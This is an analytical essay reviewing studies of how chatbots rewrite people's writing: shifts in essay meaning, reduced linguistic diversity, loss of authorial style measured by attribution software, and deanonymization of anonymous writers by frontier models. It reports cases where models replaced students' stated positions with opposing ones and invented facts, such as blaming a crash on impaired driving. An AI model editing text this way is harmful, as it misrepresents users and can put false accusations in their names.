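Abdulhai and colleagues describe the minimal condition as making only necessary corrections, but the prompt in their appendix is "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count." A model can replace half the pronouns and still follow that prompt. The 31–56% drop is therefore good evidence of how these models rewrite, but poor evidence that they ignore a request for a light edit. Claude changed more of the vocabulary under the "minimal" instruction (0.57) than under the general one (0.48).

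The grammar instruction, "Revise this essay for grammar", comes closer to what a cautious writer would ask for. The researchers measured how far each edit moved an essay's embedding. With the MiniLM embedding model and without the expert's comments, the "minimal" rewrites moved the essays by 0.347 (Gemini) and 0.240 (GPT-5 mini), while the grammar edits moved them by only 0.039 and 0.051. With Google's embedding model, the grammar edits moved them by 0.010 to 0.013.

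When the models also had the expert's comments, the last of those figures rose to 0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5 mini. This isn't surprising, because the comments covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording. A model that was also told to fix the grammar had conflicting instructions. In one case, the student's second draft adds objections to self-driving cars, and so does GPT-5 mini's "grammar" edit, presumably because the expert had asked for them.

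### Conclusions the writers had not reached

One student's essay opens with a car accident that badly hurt friends of a roommate. The first draft weighs both sides and ends with the writer wary of automatic cars and unwilling to buy one. After reading the comments, the student opposed the cars more strongly, writing that "we should not popularize self-driven cars". GPT-5 mini, asked to revise the essay, made it more favorable to them. In its version, the writer still declines to buy one but concludes, "I support the continued development and careful integration of self-driving technology".

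The same revision changed the facts. In the student's draft the car "swerved on a windy and slippery road into a tree", and alcohol comes up only later as one of several dangers for drivers in general. In GPT-5 mini's version, "impaired driving judgment" is partly to blame for the crash. If the student had sent that to a newspaper, it would have included an accusation against a real driver that the student never made. The "minimal" revision adds an invented feeling, that the accident "has haunted me".

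A second student wrote that self-driving cars would be "more of a hindrance to society than a help", and kept that sentence when revising. GPT-5 mini's "minimal" revision concludes that they "present serious trade-offs". Its grammar edit keeps the student's judgment but limits it to "the near term".

Claude's grammar edit of another essay reversed the student's reasoning. The student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready. Claude changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion, which the reason now contradicts. It also removed the "perhaps".

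Abdulhai and colleagues say that the models pushed the essays towards supporting self-driving cars. They give examples rather than a count, and not every example fits, since GPT-5 mini's general revision of the "hindrance" essay remains firmly opposed. The examples do show that an edit can replace a writer's position with one the writer rejected, even when the original essay stated the writer's position. They don't show how often this happens, though 86 essays would have been enough for a rough estimate.

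### Money, happiness and who chose to use the AI

Writers who use a chatbot themselves can reject what they dislike, which the students of 2021 could not do. So Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 native English speakers living in the United States to write an essay on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" The researchers randomly gave 55 of them a chat window with GPT-4o mini to use as they liked. The other 45 wrote alone.

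Of the 55 participants, 12 had the chatbot write none of their text and 16 had it write less than 40%. These 28 light users mostly wanted information or criticism. The other 27 relied on it heavily. The researchers sorted people into the two groups before analysing the essays, using each person's own estimate checked against the chat logs.

GPT-4o then judged whether each essay argued yes, argued no or stayed neutral. The proportion of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people who wrote alone. This is a relative increase, so if a hypothetical 40% of the unaided essays were neutral, about 68% of the heavy users' essays would be.

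Access to the chat window was randomised, but participants chose how much to use it, so the comparison between heavy users and people writing alone is not randomised. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all participants have no firm view about money and write a neutral essay 60% of the time, while the other half do so 20% of the time. The people writing alone will then produce 40% neutral essays. If only the participants without a firm view become heavy users, 60% of the heavy users' essays will be neutral. That rate is 50% higher than among the people writing alone, even if the chatbot has no effect.

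The fair comparison is between all 55 people with the chat window and all 45 without it. If the light users were neutral as often as the unaided writers, the increase across the 55 would be only about 34%, and a gap that size could easily arise by chance in a study of 100 people.

Some of the chat logs fit the idea that heavy users had no strong opinion to lose. One user asked the chatbot for ideas, then ordered an introduction arguing that people need money for basic needs but that money alone can't make them truly happy. The essay was balanced because the user had asked for balance, although the chatbot's ideas had already suggested much the same position. Another user asked the chatbot the essay question, requested an "objective" opening and then a "subjective" passage, and never told it what he or she thought. The model did not, in either conversation, overrule a view the user had expressed,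 which makes the self-driving car essays more worrying.

### Satisfied, in someone else's voice

When participants rated their finished essays, heavy users felt much less strongly than unaided writers that the essay was in their own voice, and they rated it somewhat less creative. But they were about as satisfied with it and said they had struggled about as much to write it. Abdulhai and colleagues call this a "paradox of preferences".

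These findings may not conflict, since a person can be content with a text that does its job and also know that it sounds like someone else, as people are with a form letter. The participants were earning eight dollars for an essay on a topic they hadn't chosen, for researchers who had never met them. They might have felt differently about a wedding speech. A group of 27 is also too small to show that satisfaction was equal, only that any difference was not large enough to detect. And people who care little about sounding like themselves may be the ones who let a chatbot write for them.

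The result still matters to companies that build writing tools. If they measure only user satisfaction or the number of drafts accepted, they could remove people's voices from millions of messages without seeing any change in their figures. Abdulhai and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that training causes part of the problem, because developers train chatbots to produce answers that people in general rate highly, and those ratings don't reflect what a particular user meant.

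The light users rated their essays about the same for voice as the unaided writers did, and their essays were about as varied. The light users were again a self-selected group, but the results fit the common-sense view that a writer is less likely to lose her voice if she asks a chatbot for criticism and makes the changes herself than if she pastes in its version.

Abdulhai and colleagues looked at 18,000 reviews of papers submitted to a leading AI conference, choosing papers with one review that a detector classed as human and another that it classed as AI-generated. Complaints about unclear writing made up 4.6% of the criticisms in the human reviews and 1.9% in the AI ones. The AI reviews also gave higher scores, averaging 4.43 against 4.13 (the paper's abstract gives the difference as a full point, but it is less than a third of one). However, different reviewers submitted the two reviews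 in each pair, and those who let a chatbot write for them may be more lenient anyway. As far as anyone can tell, the AI reviews also didn't start as finished drafts.

### Texts that differ less from one another

Comparing an edited text with its original shows what one writer lost, but another effect is visible only across many writers. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026), Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues studied more than 880,000 texts from seven collections: Reddit stories, local news, abstracts of computer science papers, speeches in the US Congress, Facebook posts and two sets of essays.

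For the stories, news and abstracts, the researchers scored each text's complexity using five measures, including the variety of its vocabulary, the number of words that occur only once and the distance between grammatically linked words. They then calculated the *variance* of the scores, which is higher when the texts differ more in complexity.

In one experiment, researchers had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT's release, under neutral instructions such as "rephrase" or "polish". They report that rewriting reduced the variance among the texts by 21–50%. Since variance is a squared quantity, the typical distance between a text and the average shrank by less, about 11–29%. But when Llama corrected the grammar and syntax of the abstracts, the variance rose by 23%.

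The variance also fell in real texts after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, but the cause is harder to identify. The abstracts were already becoming more uniform before the launch. In the local news, changes in the share of AI-written articles did not predict changes in variance. They did on Reddit, but the best-fitting statistical model used data from the previous 20 months, and ChatGPT had been available for only 24 months when the data ended. The experiment is better evidence that AI rewriting makes texts more alike.

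Sourati and colleagues then checked whether software could still infer writers' traits. They trained classifiers on texts by people whose traits they knew, and applied them to the same texts before and after AI rewriting. The F1 scores below combine how many cases a classifier finds with how often it is right. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows what share of the classifier's advantage over guessing was lost after rewriting.

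| Trait | Original texts | After rewriting | Random guessing | Share of the advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 52% |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 47% |
| Party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 36% |

The researchers summarise this as an average drop of six points, but the classifiers were never very good, so they lost a third or more of what they could detect. Once the texts had been rewritten, the classifiers also more often took authors for older people, for men and for Democrats, including when the author was a Republican.

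This doesn't prove that the information is gone for good. The classifiers were trained only on unedited texts, and one trained on edited texts might recover some of the traits. Many people would also be glad to be harder to profile, and Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that the loss hampers psychologists but also protects against surveillance.

Their account of which clues disappeared is less convincing. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about the study, lists the link between pronouns and extraversion among the patterns that AI rewriting weakened. That correlation was tiny to begin with and hardly changed, going from 0.064 to 0.055, but the drop took it below the conventional threshold of statistical significance. The link between age and words about the future weakened more, from −0.09 to −0.037.

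### Whether the meaning changed

The two teams seem to contradict each other on whether rewriting preserves meaning. Sourati and colleagues conclude that it retains the "core content", but Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that language models "consistently alter the intended meaning".

The teams gave their models different instructions, which explains some of this. Several of Sourati's forbid changes of substance, such as those to polish a text "without changing its meaning" or formalise it "without adding or removing content". The instructions Abdulhai and colleagues print contain no such condition, and two ask for new material.

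The texts also differed, since a Reddit story has no thesis for an editor to soften. In one of Sourati's examples, somebody strapped to a wooden chair struggles to get free. In the "academic" rewrite, "limited torsional mobility of the torso remained", meaning the prisoner can still turn a little. The events are the same, so by one standard the model has kept the meaning, but the scene has lost its suspense.

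Both teams relied largely on embeddings but drew opposite conclusions from them. Sourati and colleagues compared embeddings of each text before and after rewriting. The cosine similarity was above 0.95 in 87% of cases, which they took as a sign that the meaning had survived. Abdulhai and colleagues plotted embeddings on a chart and found that the AI revisions moved the texts much further than the students' own revisions did, and that the AI revisions all went in roughly the same direction. They took this as a sign that the meaning had changed.

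Neither inference is safe. An embedding summarizes a whole text, so it can change very little even when an edit reverses the meaning of one crucial sentence. Claude's swap of "perks" and "cons" changed a few words and left the topic alone, so it would probably barely affect a similarity score. The tiny movement after grammar edits is therefore only weak evidence that those edits were harmless.

A large shift in a text's embedding can just as well come from style. Embeddings change with formal vocabulary and, as Liu and Shu found with Reddit comments, with length. Abdulhai's expanded essays are far longer than the originals, so their embeddings would have shifted even if the student had agreed with every added sentence.

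The scores are also hard to interpret without a baseline, such as the score van Nuenen gave for random pairs of texts. Sourati and colleagues used an older OpenAI embedding model, ada-002, which tends to give even unrelated English texts a score of around 0.7. A score of 0.95 is then about five sixths of the way from unrelated to identical, which is high, but the two texts could still reach different conclusions. The standard version of MiniLM processes only about the first 256 word pieces of a text, so unless Abdulhai and colleagues split up the essays, the MiniLM figures would not reflect many of the final paragraphs, where students usually put their conclusions.

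Sourati's own results show that a high similarity score can hide substantial changes. Some of the classifiers used the same ada-002 embeddings as the similarity score, and they too became worse at recognising the authors' traits after rewriting. The rewritten speeches in Congress were similar enough to the originals to count as having the same meaning, yet software mistook some Republicans for Democrats. Perhaps only the manner had changed, but a similarity score can't distinguish that from a change in what the speaker was arguing.

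Sourati and colleagues also used human raters. Four of the researchers compared 20 pairs of Reddit texts and gave them an average of 2.97 out of 3 for similarity of information. That is good evidence about stories, but the sample was small, the raters knew what the study was about, and they rated no arguments.

The most likely explanation is that both teams are right about different parts of a text. Most of the information in an essay survives an AI edit, so the whole essay scores high. But the claims an author cares about most may take up only two or three sentences, and a model that tends toward balance can soften them without lowering the score much.

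### A test that would decide it

A better test would ask readers what the author thinks. Some readers would see the original essay and others the edited one, without knowing which they had. All of them would answer the same questions. Is the author for or against? How sure is the author? What reasons does the author give, and what events does the author describe? Readers disagree even about an identical text, so the experimenter would subtract that:

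change in meaning = P(a reader of the original and a reader of the edit disagree) − P(two readers of the original disagree)

If two readers of the same original disagree about the author's position 10% of the time, and readers of different versions disagree 25% of the time, editing accounts for 15 percentage points of the disagreement. The experimenter should also give the same instruction to a human copy-editor, since people alter each other's meaning too. Invented facts, like the impaired driver, should be counted separately, because one invented fact can do more harm than a slightly softer conclusion.

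The 86 essays would be a good place to start, because the students' second drafts show how their own thinking developed. But those students are no longer available to judge the edits. A new group of writers could record their opinions before writing, for instance on a scale from 0 to 100, and afterwards mark which of the chatbot's changes they stand by. Some would surely change their minds while reading the chatbot's version and prefer its conclusion. That is a legitimate result of editing, and only the writer can tell it apart from distortion.

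Even if none of 86 edits changed a conclusion, the true rate of such changes could be as high as about 3.5%, or one text in 29. At that rate, someone who has a chatbot polish several emails a day could get one with a changed conclusion every week or so.

The choice of model could also matter. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku are their makers' smaller, cheaper models, and the three that Sourati and colleagues tested date from 2022 to 2024. A larger and newer model would probably be better at fixing the grammar and leaving everything else alone, because that mostly requires following an instruction. It is less obvious that it would do better when someone simply asks it to revise an essay, because the person hasn't said what to preserve.

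An experimenter could test whether an instruction prevents a chatbot from changing a writer's meaning by giving the same drafts to a small and a large model from one company. Each model would edit the drafts once with a plain request and once with an added line telling it not to change any claim, fact or degree of certainty. If the added line worked for both models, companies could build it into their editing tools at almost no cost. If it worked only for the large model, edits could still change the opinions expressed in the texts of people using free versions that run the small model.

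## Whether a rewritten text still sounds like its writer

Sourati and colleagues found that software gets worse at guessing a writer's age, political party or personality after an AI has rewritten the text. But friends recognise the particular person who wrote something, not just her age and politics. Authorship attribution software also tries to identify the individual, and researchers have begun to use it to measure how much of a writer's style remains after an edit.

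### How software recognises a writer

The simplest programs for telling writers apart start with a collection of texts by each person. They count how often each person uses every word, pair of words and run of two to four characters, including spaces and punctuation. They give extra weight to items that few texts contain, then learn which counts best separate one writer from the others. They can easily spot a clerk who writes "needful" every day or someone who leaves out the space after a comma.

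A *style embedding* is an embedding designed to place texts by the same writer close together. An ordinary embedding would put two people's apologies for shouting in a restaurant near each other, because they are about the same thing. A style embedding should put each apology nearer to its own writer's other texts, whatever their subject.

LUAR, a widely used style embedding, comes from Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Universal Authorship Representations*. They trained it on comments by a million users of the forum site Reddit. At each step, the software picks 128 users at random and takes two bundles of comments from each, which makes 256 bundles. A neural network turns every bundle into a list of 512 numbers. Training then adjusts the network so that each bundle *i* ends up closest to its partner *j*, the other bundle by the same person. It does so by raising this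 quantity:

exp(s_ij / 0.01) / Σ exp(s_ik / 0.01)

Here *s* is the cosine similarity between two lists, and the sum runs over all 255 other bundles *k*. Dividing by 0.01 magnifies small differences, so a partner with a similarity of 0.70 counts about seven times as much as a stranger with 0.68. Training therefore strongly rewards small improvements in telling people apart.

The network is trained to match comments by the same person without being given a definition of style, so it uses whatever features help. Reddit users write about many subjects, so subject is an unreliable clue and the network has to rely more on how people write. Amazon reviewers seem to range less widely, and a network trained on their reviews did poorly on Reddit, where it put the right user among its top eight candidates only 23.7% of the time. The Reddit-trained network did so for 68.9% of Amazon reviewers. Rivera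 Soto and colleagues concluded that such models are not universal. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?*, a 2023 study of the same kind of model, warns that "completely disentangling style from topic may be beyond reach".

In *The Assistant Erased You*, Ushna Malik and Moiz Sadiq Awan shuffled the words of each text to see what embeddings rely on. The share of texts matched to the right author fell only from 38.5% to 36% with MiniLM, an ordinary embedding, but from 71% to 20.5% with LUAR. LUAR therefore depends heavily on how people put words together, whereas MiniLM depends mostly on which words are there. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) compared six style-embedding models and found that a version of LUAR was the best at telling same-author pairs of texts from different-author pairs.

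### What rewriting removes

Malik and Awan turned attribution into a measure of loss, which they call the *Idiolect Erasure Rate* (IER):

IER = attribution accuracy on the original texts − attribution accuracy on the rewritten texts

The main test used 200 posts by 50 bloggers who wrote before generative AI existed. The software, LUAR, learned each blogger's style from their other posts, then matched 163 of the 200 (81.5%) to the right blogger. After a language model rewrote the 200 posts for clarity and professionalism, LUAR matched 30 (15%), so the IER was 66.5 points. Guessing would get about four right.

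They repeated the test on work emails from the energy company Enron and on Reuters news articles, and also with a program that counts words and sequences of characters.

| | Blog posts | Work emails | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers to choose from | 50 | 20 | 25 |
| Right by guessing | 2% | 5% | 4% |
| LUAR, original texts | 81.5% | 71.3% | 71.0% |
| LUAR, rewritten texts | 15.0% | 18.8% | 70.0% |
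| **Loss with LUAR (points)** | 66.5 | 52.5 | 1.0 |
| Counting program, original texts | 81.0% | 93.8% | 91.0% |
| Counting program, rewritten texts | 42.5% | 65.1% | 81.0% |
| **Loss with counting program (points)** | 38.5 | 28.7 | 10.0 |

The email result is the least precise because it comes from only 80 messages by 20 people. The drop in LUAR's accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 31 to 71 points. Some of the emails also ended with their writers' names, which made them easy to attribute. When Malik and Awan removed the sign-offs and quoted text, LUAR's accuracy on the originals fell from 71% to 58%, but rewriting still lowered accuracy by 39 points.

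The one-point loss on news is too small to distinguish from chance, but it doesn't show that the journalists kept their voices. Each of the 25 reporters covered a fixed beat, so a program could still identify them by subject, such as the car industry, even if it could no longer recognize their style. A separate check that used only function words, such as "the" and "but", was much worse at identifying the journalists after rewriting. An IER therefore depends on the assistant, the instruction, the attribution software and the collection of texts, and a company could get a flattering score for its assistant by testing it on writers who each stick to one subject.

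Lighter edits did less harm. When the model corrected only grammar and spelling, the counting program lost 5 points on the blogs and a statistically insignificant 3.7 on the emails. LUAR lost 15 points when a grammar corrector that doesn't generate text made the edits, against 66.5 for the full rewrite. Malik and Awan conclude that the effect is specific to generative rewriting. That goes a little too far, because a corrector changes far fewer words than a rewrite does, and they did not compare edits of equal size. Fifteen points is also a fair amount to lose when a tool only fixes mistakes, which suggests that software recognises people partly by their mistakes.

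The model that did most of the rewriting, Qwen2.5-1.5B, is tiny by current standards. Rewriting by two commercial assistants, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Flash, which are also small and not recent, lowered LUAR's score by 58.5 and 60.5 points on the blogs, and by about as much as Qwen's rewriting did on the emails. Van Nuenen tested larger models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, as of March 2026. He compared each rewritten story with all 300 originals on measures of style such as word length and the variety of character runs, and checked whether the closest original was the story's source. It was for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's, compared with 0.3% expected by chance. Newer and larger models can therefore erase a style just as thoroughly, but how much of it survives depends on the model.

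Having more rewritten text from a writer doesn't make up for the loss of their style. When LUAR had to choose among 20 bloggers, it identified every one of them once it had eight original posts from each. With rewritten posts, its accuracy levelled off at about 50%, however many it pooled. The rewriting model pushes everyone's writing in much the same direction, so its changes don't average out across posts as random ones would.

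Rewriting may have changed some of the bloggers' recognizable traits rather than removed them, though. Malik and Awan's software was trained only on original texts, so it could not learn what each blogger's writing looks like after rewriting. In *I Am No One*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) rewrote online reviews to hide who had written them. The F1 score of software trained on the originals fell from 77 to 21. Software also trained on rewritten reviews scored 35, so it could still detect some trace of the reviewers.

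*Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (Sawant, 2026) reports a similar result for an AI that wrote posts in imitation of 50 bloggers. Given two pairs of imitations, LUAR identified the pair that imitated the same blogger about 92% of the time. When it had to match imitations to the bloggers' real posts, it was right only 63% of the time, where chance is 50%. The imitations varied by blogger, but all of them kept the AI's own style. For a friend who knows only the blogger's real posts, this is nearly as bad as losing the blogger's style altogether, at least until the friend gets used to the new one.

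Readers may not realise that an AI was involved, either. Malik and Awan use the term *double erasure* for a text that software can neither trace to its writer nor recognise as AI-assisted. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, help explain how this can happen. Text that an AI writes from scratch has a vocabulary about two standard deviations more varied than that of human writing, and it uses words more evenly. In 273,420 AI edits of human texts, vocabulary became only slightly more varied and word use became less even. A detector trained to recognise the traits of generated text may therefore miss edited text, though neural networks built to detect editing do considerably better.

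### Asking the model to keep the writer's voice

Malik and Awan also told the model to improve the texts while preserving the author's voice. This helped with the counting program, but LUAR still lost most of its ability to identify the writers.

When Van Nuenen asked models to improve stories while keeping the author's voice and emotional tone, the increases in emotional words and word length were about 55% smaller than without that instruction, and contractions stayed at roughly their original level. But the instruction did little to stop the models from removing first-person pronouns and function words, reducing that drop by only 10–15%. The rewritten stories also still had fewer explanatory words like "because" and more phrases that look back on events, like "I now realize."

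One likely reason is that the model has to both improve the text and leave it alone. Another is that most people who say "voice" mean warmth or tone, and rarely the proportion of small words, which attribution software relies on and the models kept changing. The model also has only one text, so it cannot tell whether a missing comma is a slip or a habit.

A more specific instruction might work better. Khan and colleagues had a language model read five texts by one person and describe that person's sentence length, vocabulary, punctuation and tone. They used the description to tell a model what to remove, but an editing tool could use it as a list of what to keep. This may not work, because one of Sawant's imitation methods used such a profile, and its imitations were no closer to the real bloggers' writing by LUAR's measure than those of the other methods. But those imitations started from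 a neutral summary of the content, while an editing tool starts from the writer's own sentences and only has to leave enough of them unchanged.

### Eighty-one people try to sound like themselves

The AI can also write a first draft for the person to edit. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, tested whether people can make such a draft sound like themselves. They recruited participants online, and each chose six of eight kinds of text in which personal style matters, including wedding vows, apologies, eulogies and letters of condolence. The analysis covers the 81 people who finished and edited at least one draft.

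For each text, participants first wrote down invented details, such as where the couple met. In two of the six tasks, they then wrote the text alone. In the other four, OpenAI's o4-mini turned the details into a draft of about 150 words, and participants spent at least two minutes editing it to sound authentic.

For the tasks that participants considered most dependent on personal style, editing raised the AI drafts' average LUAR similarity to the participant's own unassisted writing from 0.51 to 0.56 and lowered their similarity to AI-written texts from 0.73 to 0.69. The texts moved more towards the participant's own writing than towards other participants' writing, so the edits did more than make the drafts sound generally more human. But they closed only about two fifths of the gap between the two similarity scores, and the finished texts were still closer to the AI's style than to their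 writers'.

Some edits changed a text's style much more than others. In a letter of apology to a friend called Jennifer, the participant switched to British spelling, added "(wrongly)" to the description of their feelings, and regretted causing "a bit of a scene in the restaurant to put it mildly!" The letter's similarity to the participant's own writing rose by 0.20, and an AI detector's rating changed from almost certainly AI-written to almost certainly human-written. In a set of wedding vows, the participant changed "My love" to "My soon to be husband" and "quick wit" to "love", and left most of the rest. The edited vows were slightly less similar to the participant's own writing than the draft, and the detector's score didn't change.

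The participants nevertheless rated their edited texts just as true to their personal style as the ones they had written alone. The two sets of ratings differed by about a hundredth of a standard deviation. When asked how they would like to write such texts in future, 58 of the 81 chose to edit an AI draft, 20 preferred to write alone and three would use the draft as it was.

Writers tended to give higher ratings to texts that LUAR scored as closer to their own writing. The correlation was 0.24, so LUAR's scores account for only about 6% of the variation in the ratings.

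### The writer's feeling or the computed distance

If the two measures disagree this much, somebody who builds or buys a writing tool has to decide which one to believe.

The computed distance is less objective than it looks. One participant added two lines to a draft, misspelling "another" as "anotjer" and leaving out the spaces after two commas. The draft's similarity to that person's own writing rose from 0.57 to 0.80. With the spelling and spacing corrected, it was only 0.70, so more than two fifths of the improvement came from a typo and two missing spaces. This participant never put a space after a comma, so LUAR detected a real habit, but the participant and the person the message was about probably wouldn't consider that habit the heart of the message.

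Some edits that mattered to people would barely change such a score. One participant replaced "Zoom" with "WhatsApp video call", another added language from a traditional Church of England eulogy, and someone cut "an amazing spirit, one whose generosity knew no bounds" to "an amazing man". Baumler and colleagues point out that software that flagged leftover traces of AI could end up defining what it means for people to sound like themselves, which the writer has a better claim to decide.

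The finding that edited texts stayed closer to the AI's style is also weaker evidence of a lost voice than it seems, because AI texts are very similar to one another. In Sawant's experiment, AI imitations of two different bloggers had an average LUAR similarity of 0.86, while two sets of real posts by the same blogger scored only 0.76. A text that is half AI and half human will therefore tend to score closer to the AI's style, even if every human word in it is typical of its writer. Baumler and colleagues also compared eulogies with birthday speeches and apologies with vows, which would make anyone's writing look less consistent, and they acknowledge that this may have made the texts seem less like their writers than they were. It would help to know how similar each participant's two unassisted texts were to each other, since no edited text can reasonably be expected to score higher than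 that.

The first argument for the computed distance is that people overlooked many signs of AI writing. The AI drafts contained 254 em dashes, and participants removed 23% of them. "Exploring", "guiding" and "understanding" each appeared about 20 to 50 times in the AI-written texts and at most once in the texts people wrote alone. Participants had between 15 and 30 chances to delete each word and did so twice. They seem to have removed the signs of AI they had heard about and left the rest.

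The AI's draft may also distort their judgment. Someone who has just spent several minutes editing an AI-drafted apology can compare her version with the draft, which is worse, but not with the apology she would have written on her own. The edited text feels like hers because she improved it. The participants had another reason to judge generously, since Baumler and colleagues had told them they would get a three-dollar bonus only if their style was consistent throughout, though everyone received it in the end.

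Writers also can't see how their texts compare with other people's. The edited texts by different participants were clearly more alike than the unassisted ones. This comparison is fairer than the one between a writer and the AI, because it compares one group of people's texts with another's. Each of the 81 participants could sincerely feel that a text was personal while everyone's texts were shifting in the same direction.

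Having another chatbot judge the style is a shortcut, but it can rate imitations above the writer's own work. In Sawant's test, the judging model first listed five traits of each blogger's style and then checked the texts for them. It found 54% of the traits in imitations that another model had written from a style profile, but only 43% in the bloggers' real posts. The judge was probably checking for the kind of trait that language models notice, which the style profile would also have contained. Across 1,000 imitations, the judge's scores, LUAR's scores and a comparison of function words were almost completely unrelated to one another.

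The writer's feeling should decide whether a particular text goes out. If a man is happy to read his edited vows aloud, a score of 0.56 is no reason to stop him. But his satisfaction is weak evidence that the tool preserves people's style, and a company that makes that claim should also report a measurement.

Neither measure shows whether the bride would think the vows sounded like him, which is probably what most people care about. Baumler and colleagues tested no readers, and nobody was going to receive the letters in their study. Malik and Awan say their rate concerns recognition by computers. Friends might recognize a writer better than LUAR does because they know the writer's jokes and stories, much as the software could still tell the Reuters reporters apart by their beats. They might also do worse, since few people notice how often a friend uses "but".

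A small experiment could test this. Five friends who share a group chat could each contribute twenty old messages, with names and obvious events removed. A chatbot would rewrite half of the messages, a human copy-editor would rewrite a quarter, and the rest would stay unchanged. Each friend would then guess who had written the others' messages. The drop in correct guesses for the chatbot's rewrites would show how often they keep friends from recognizing the writer, and the drop for the copy-editor's would show how much of that effect comes from any editing.

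### When the writer doesn't want to be recognised

A whistleblower, or someone asking a forum about an illness, benefits when a rewrite removes more of their style, and the need for this has grown quickly. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously* (2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper described giving 125 unpublished words of her own to Claude Opus 4.7, without any information about her account. The model named her as the most likely author, while ChatGPT and Gemini named other writers. Piper notes that the passage was plainly the start of a political column, which narrowed the list of possible authors. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reported that one of its own writers got the same result with part of his book, but that Claude couldn't identify people who had published nothing under their real names.

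By November the models had improved. *Frontier models need only one text* (Iyyer, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews that had never been public, from a 2020 machine-learning conference. It had no web access, no list of candidates and no samples of the reviewers' writing. It also identified the usernames behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. The results depended on how much of a person's writing the model had seen in training, so prolific writers are the easiest to identify.

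People who have published little can still be identified by someone who has a shortlist of possible writers and samples of writing from each. Malik and Awan's email test closely resembles this situation. Suppose a manager receives an anonymous complaint and has the mailboxes of the 20 people who could have sent it. If the complaint resembles ordinary work email with the names removed, LUAR would identify the sender 58% of the time. If the sender first has a chatbot rewrite it, that drops to about 19%, still nearly four times the 5% expected from guessing. A second and third complaint would help the manager, since in a test with 20 bloggers the software identified about half of them once it had enough rewritten posts.

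Rewriting hides a writer's identity better when the writer asks for that. In Khan and colleagues' test with ten bloggers, the attribution score fell from 66 on the original posts to 37 after a plain paraphrase, and to 26 when the model knew the blogger's habits and was told to suppress them. Asking for a neutral style, with no description of the blogger, did slightly better, at 24, but distorted the content a little more. These results came from a small Llama model; a different small model kept more of the wording and left the score at 49. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) have the software explain how it identified the author of a news article, then turn the explanation into instructions for a rewrite.

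Disguising a writer's style can also change the meaning. In one of Khan's examples, a blogger had read an article "on human stupidity", and the rewrite changed this to a piece about "human behavior patterns", which hides the blogger but loses the joke. Rewriting also can't conceal facts that only a few people know. Khan and colleagues suspect that their attribution software was using leftover content as well as style, and a conference reviewer's expertise must similarly help a model like Claude Fable 5.2 identify the writer.

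The ordinary "make this clearer" rewrite is poorly suited both to hiding a writer's identity and to keeping her style. It leaves the person with the complaint easier to identify than she may think, and it removes most of the style from a letter whose writer wanted to keep it. Malik and Awan propose a "fingerprint budget", a control that lets users decide how much of their style stays in the text. The person writing the complaint would set it to zero and the person writing the vows would set it to the maximum, though no current prompt seems able to keep that much of the style.

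## Training a model to write as one person writes

Chatbots keep little of a writer's style even on request, partly because of how developers train them. Once a model has learned to predict text, its developer has it write several answers to the same request and pays raters to say which they prefer. The developer uses those choices to build a *reward model*, a program that predicts how much raters will like a text. Further training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty that limits how far the model moves from where it started.

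The raters know nothing about the person who will sign the text. When they read the Indian clerk's email, they can judge only whether they would like to receive it. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) describes the result as a collective voice that suits "no one in particular".

Even a mild preference among raters can nearly wipe out a phrase. In theory, the trained model produces a text *y* with probability proportional to

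(probability of *y* before this training) × e^(r(y)/α)

where r(y) is the reward model's score and α is the strength of the penalty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model was equally likely to write "Kindly do the needful" and "Please complete the task", and that 60% of raters prefer the second. In the usual kind of reward model, a 60–40 split means a difference in score of about 0.41. With α at 0.1, the trained model writes the standard phrase about 58 times as often as the clerk's. Four raters in ten liked her phrase better, and it now turns up about 2% of the time. Real training only approximates the formula, but it pulls the same way.

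The mathematics works with a single rater, so the clerk could do all the rating herself. But this kind of training usually takes thousands of comparisons, and 2,000 of them at a minute each would take her 33 hours. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to train models on a person's existing writing, such as old emails, and on the corrections she makes anyway.

### Old texts in the prompt

Pasting a few of one's own texts into a chatbot and asking for another in the same style takes almost no effort. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works for some 400 ordinary writers. For each real text, one model summarised the content, and another wrote a new text from the summary, with either five samples of the writer's work or none. Attribution software trained on the writers' real texts then named the five most likely writers of each new text. The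 table gives the share of new texts for which the original writer was among the five, when Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the imitations.

| | News articles | Work emails | Forum posts | Blogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author's real texts | 95% | 80% | 90% | 96% |
| Imitation with five samples | 92% | 60% | 36% | 44% |
| Imitation with no samples | 88% | 29% | 19% | 20% |
| Guessing | 10% | 3% | 5% | 5% |

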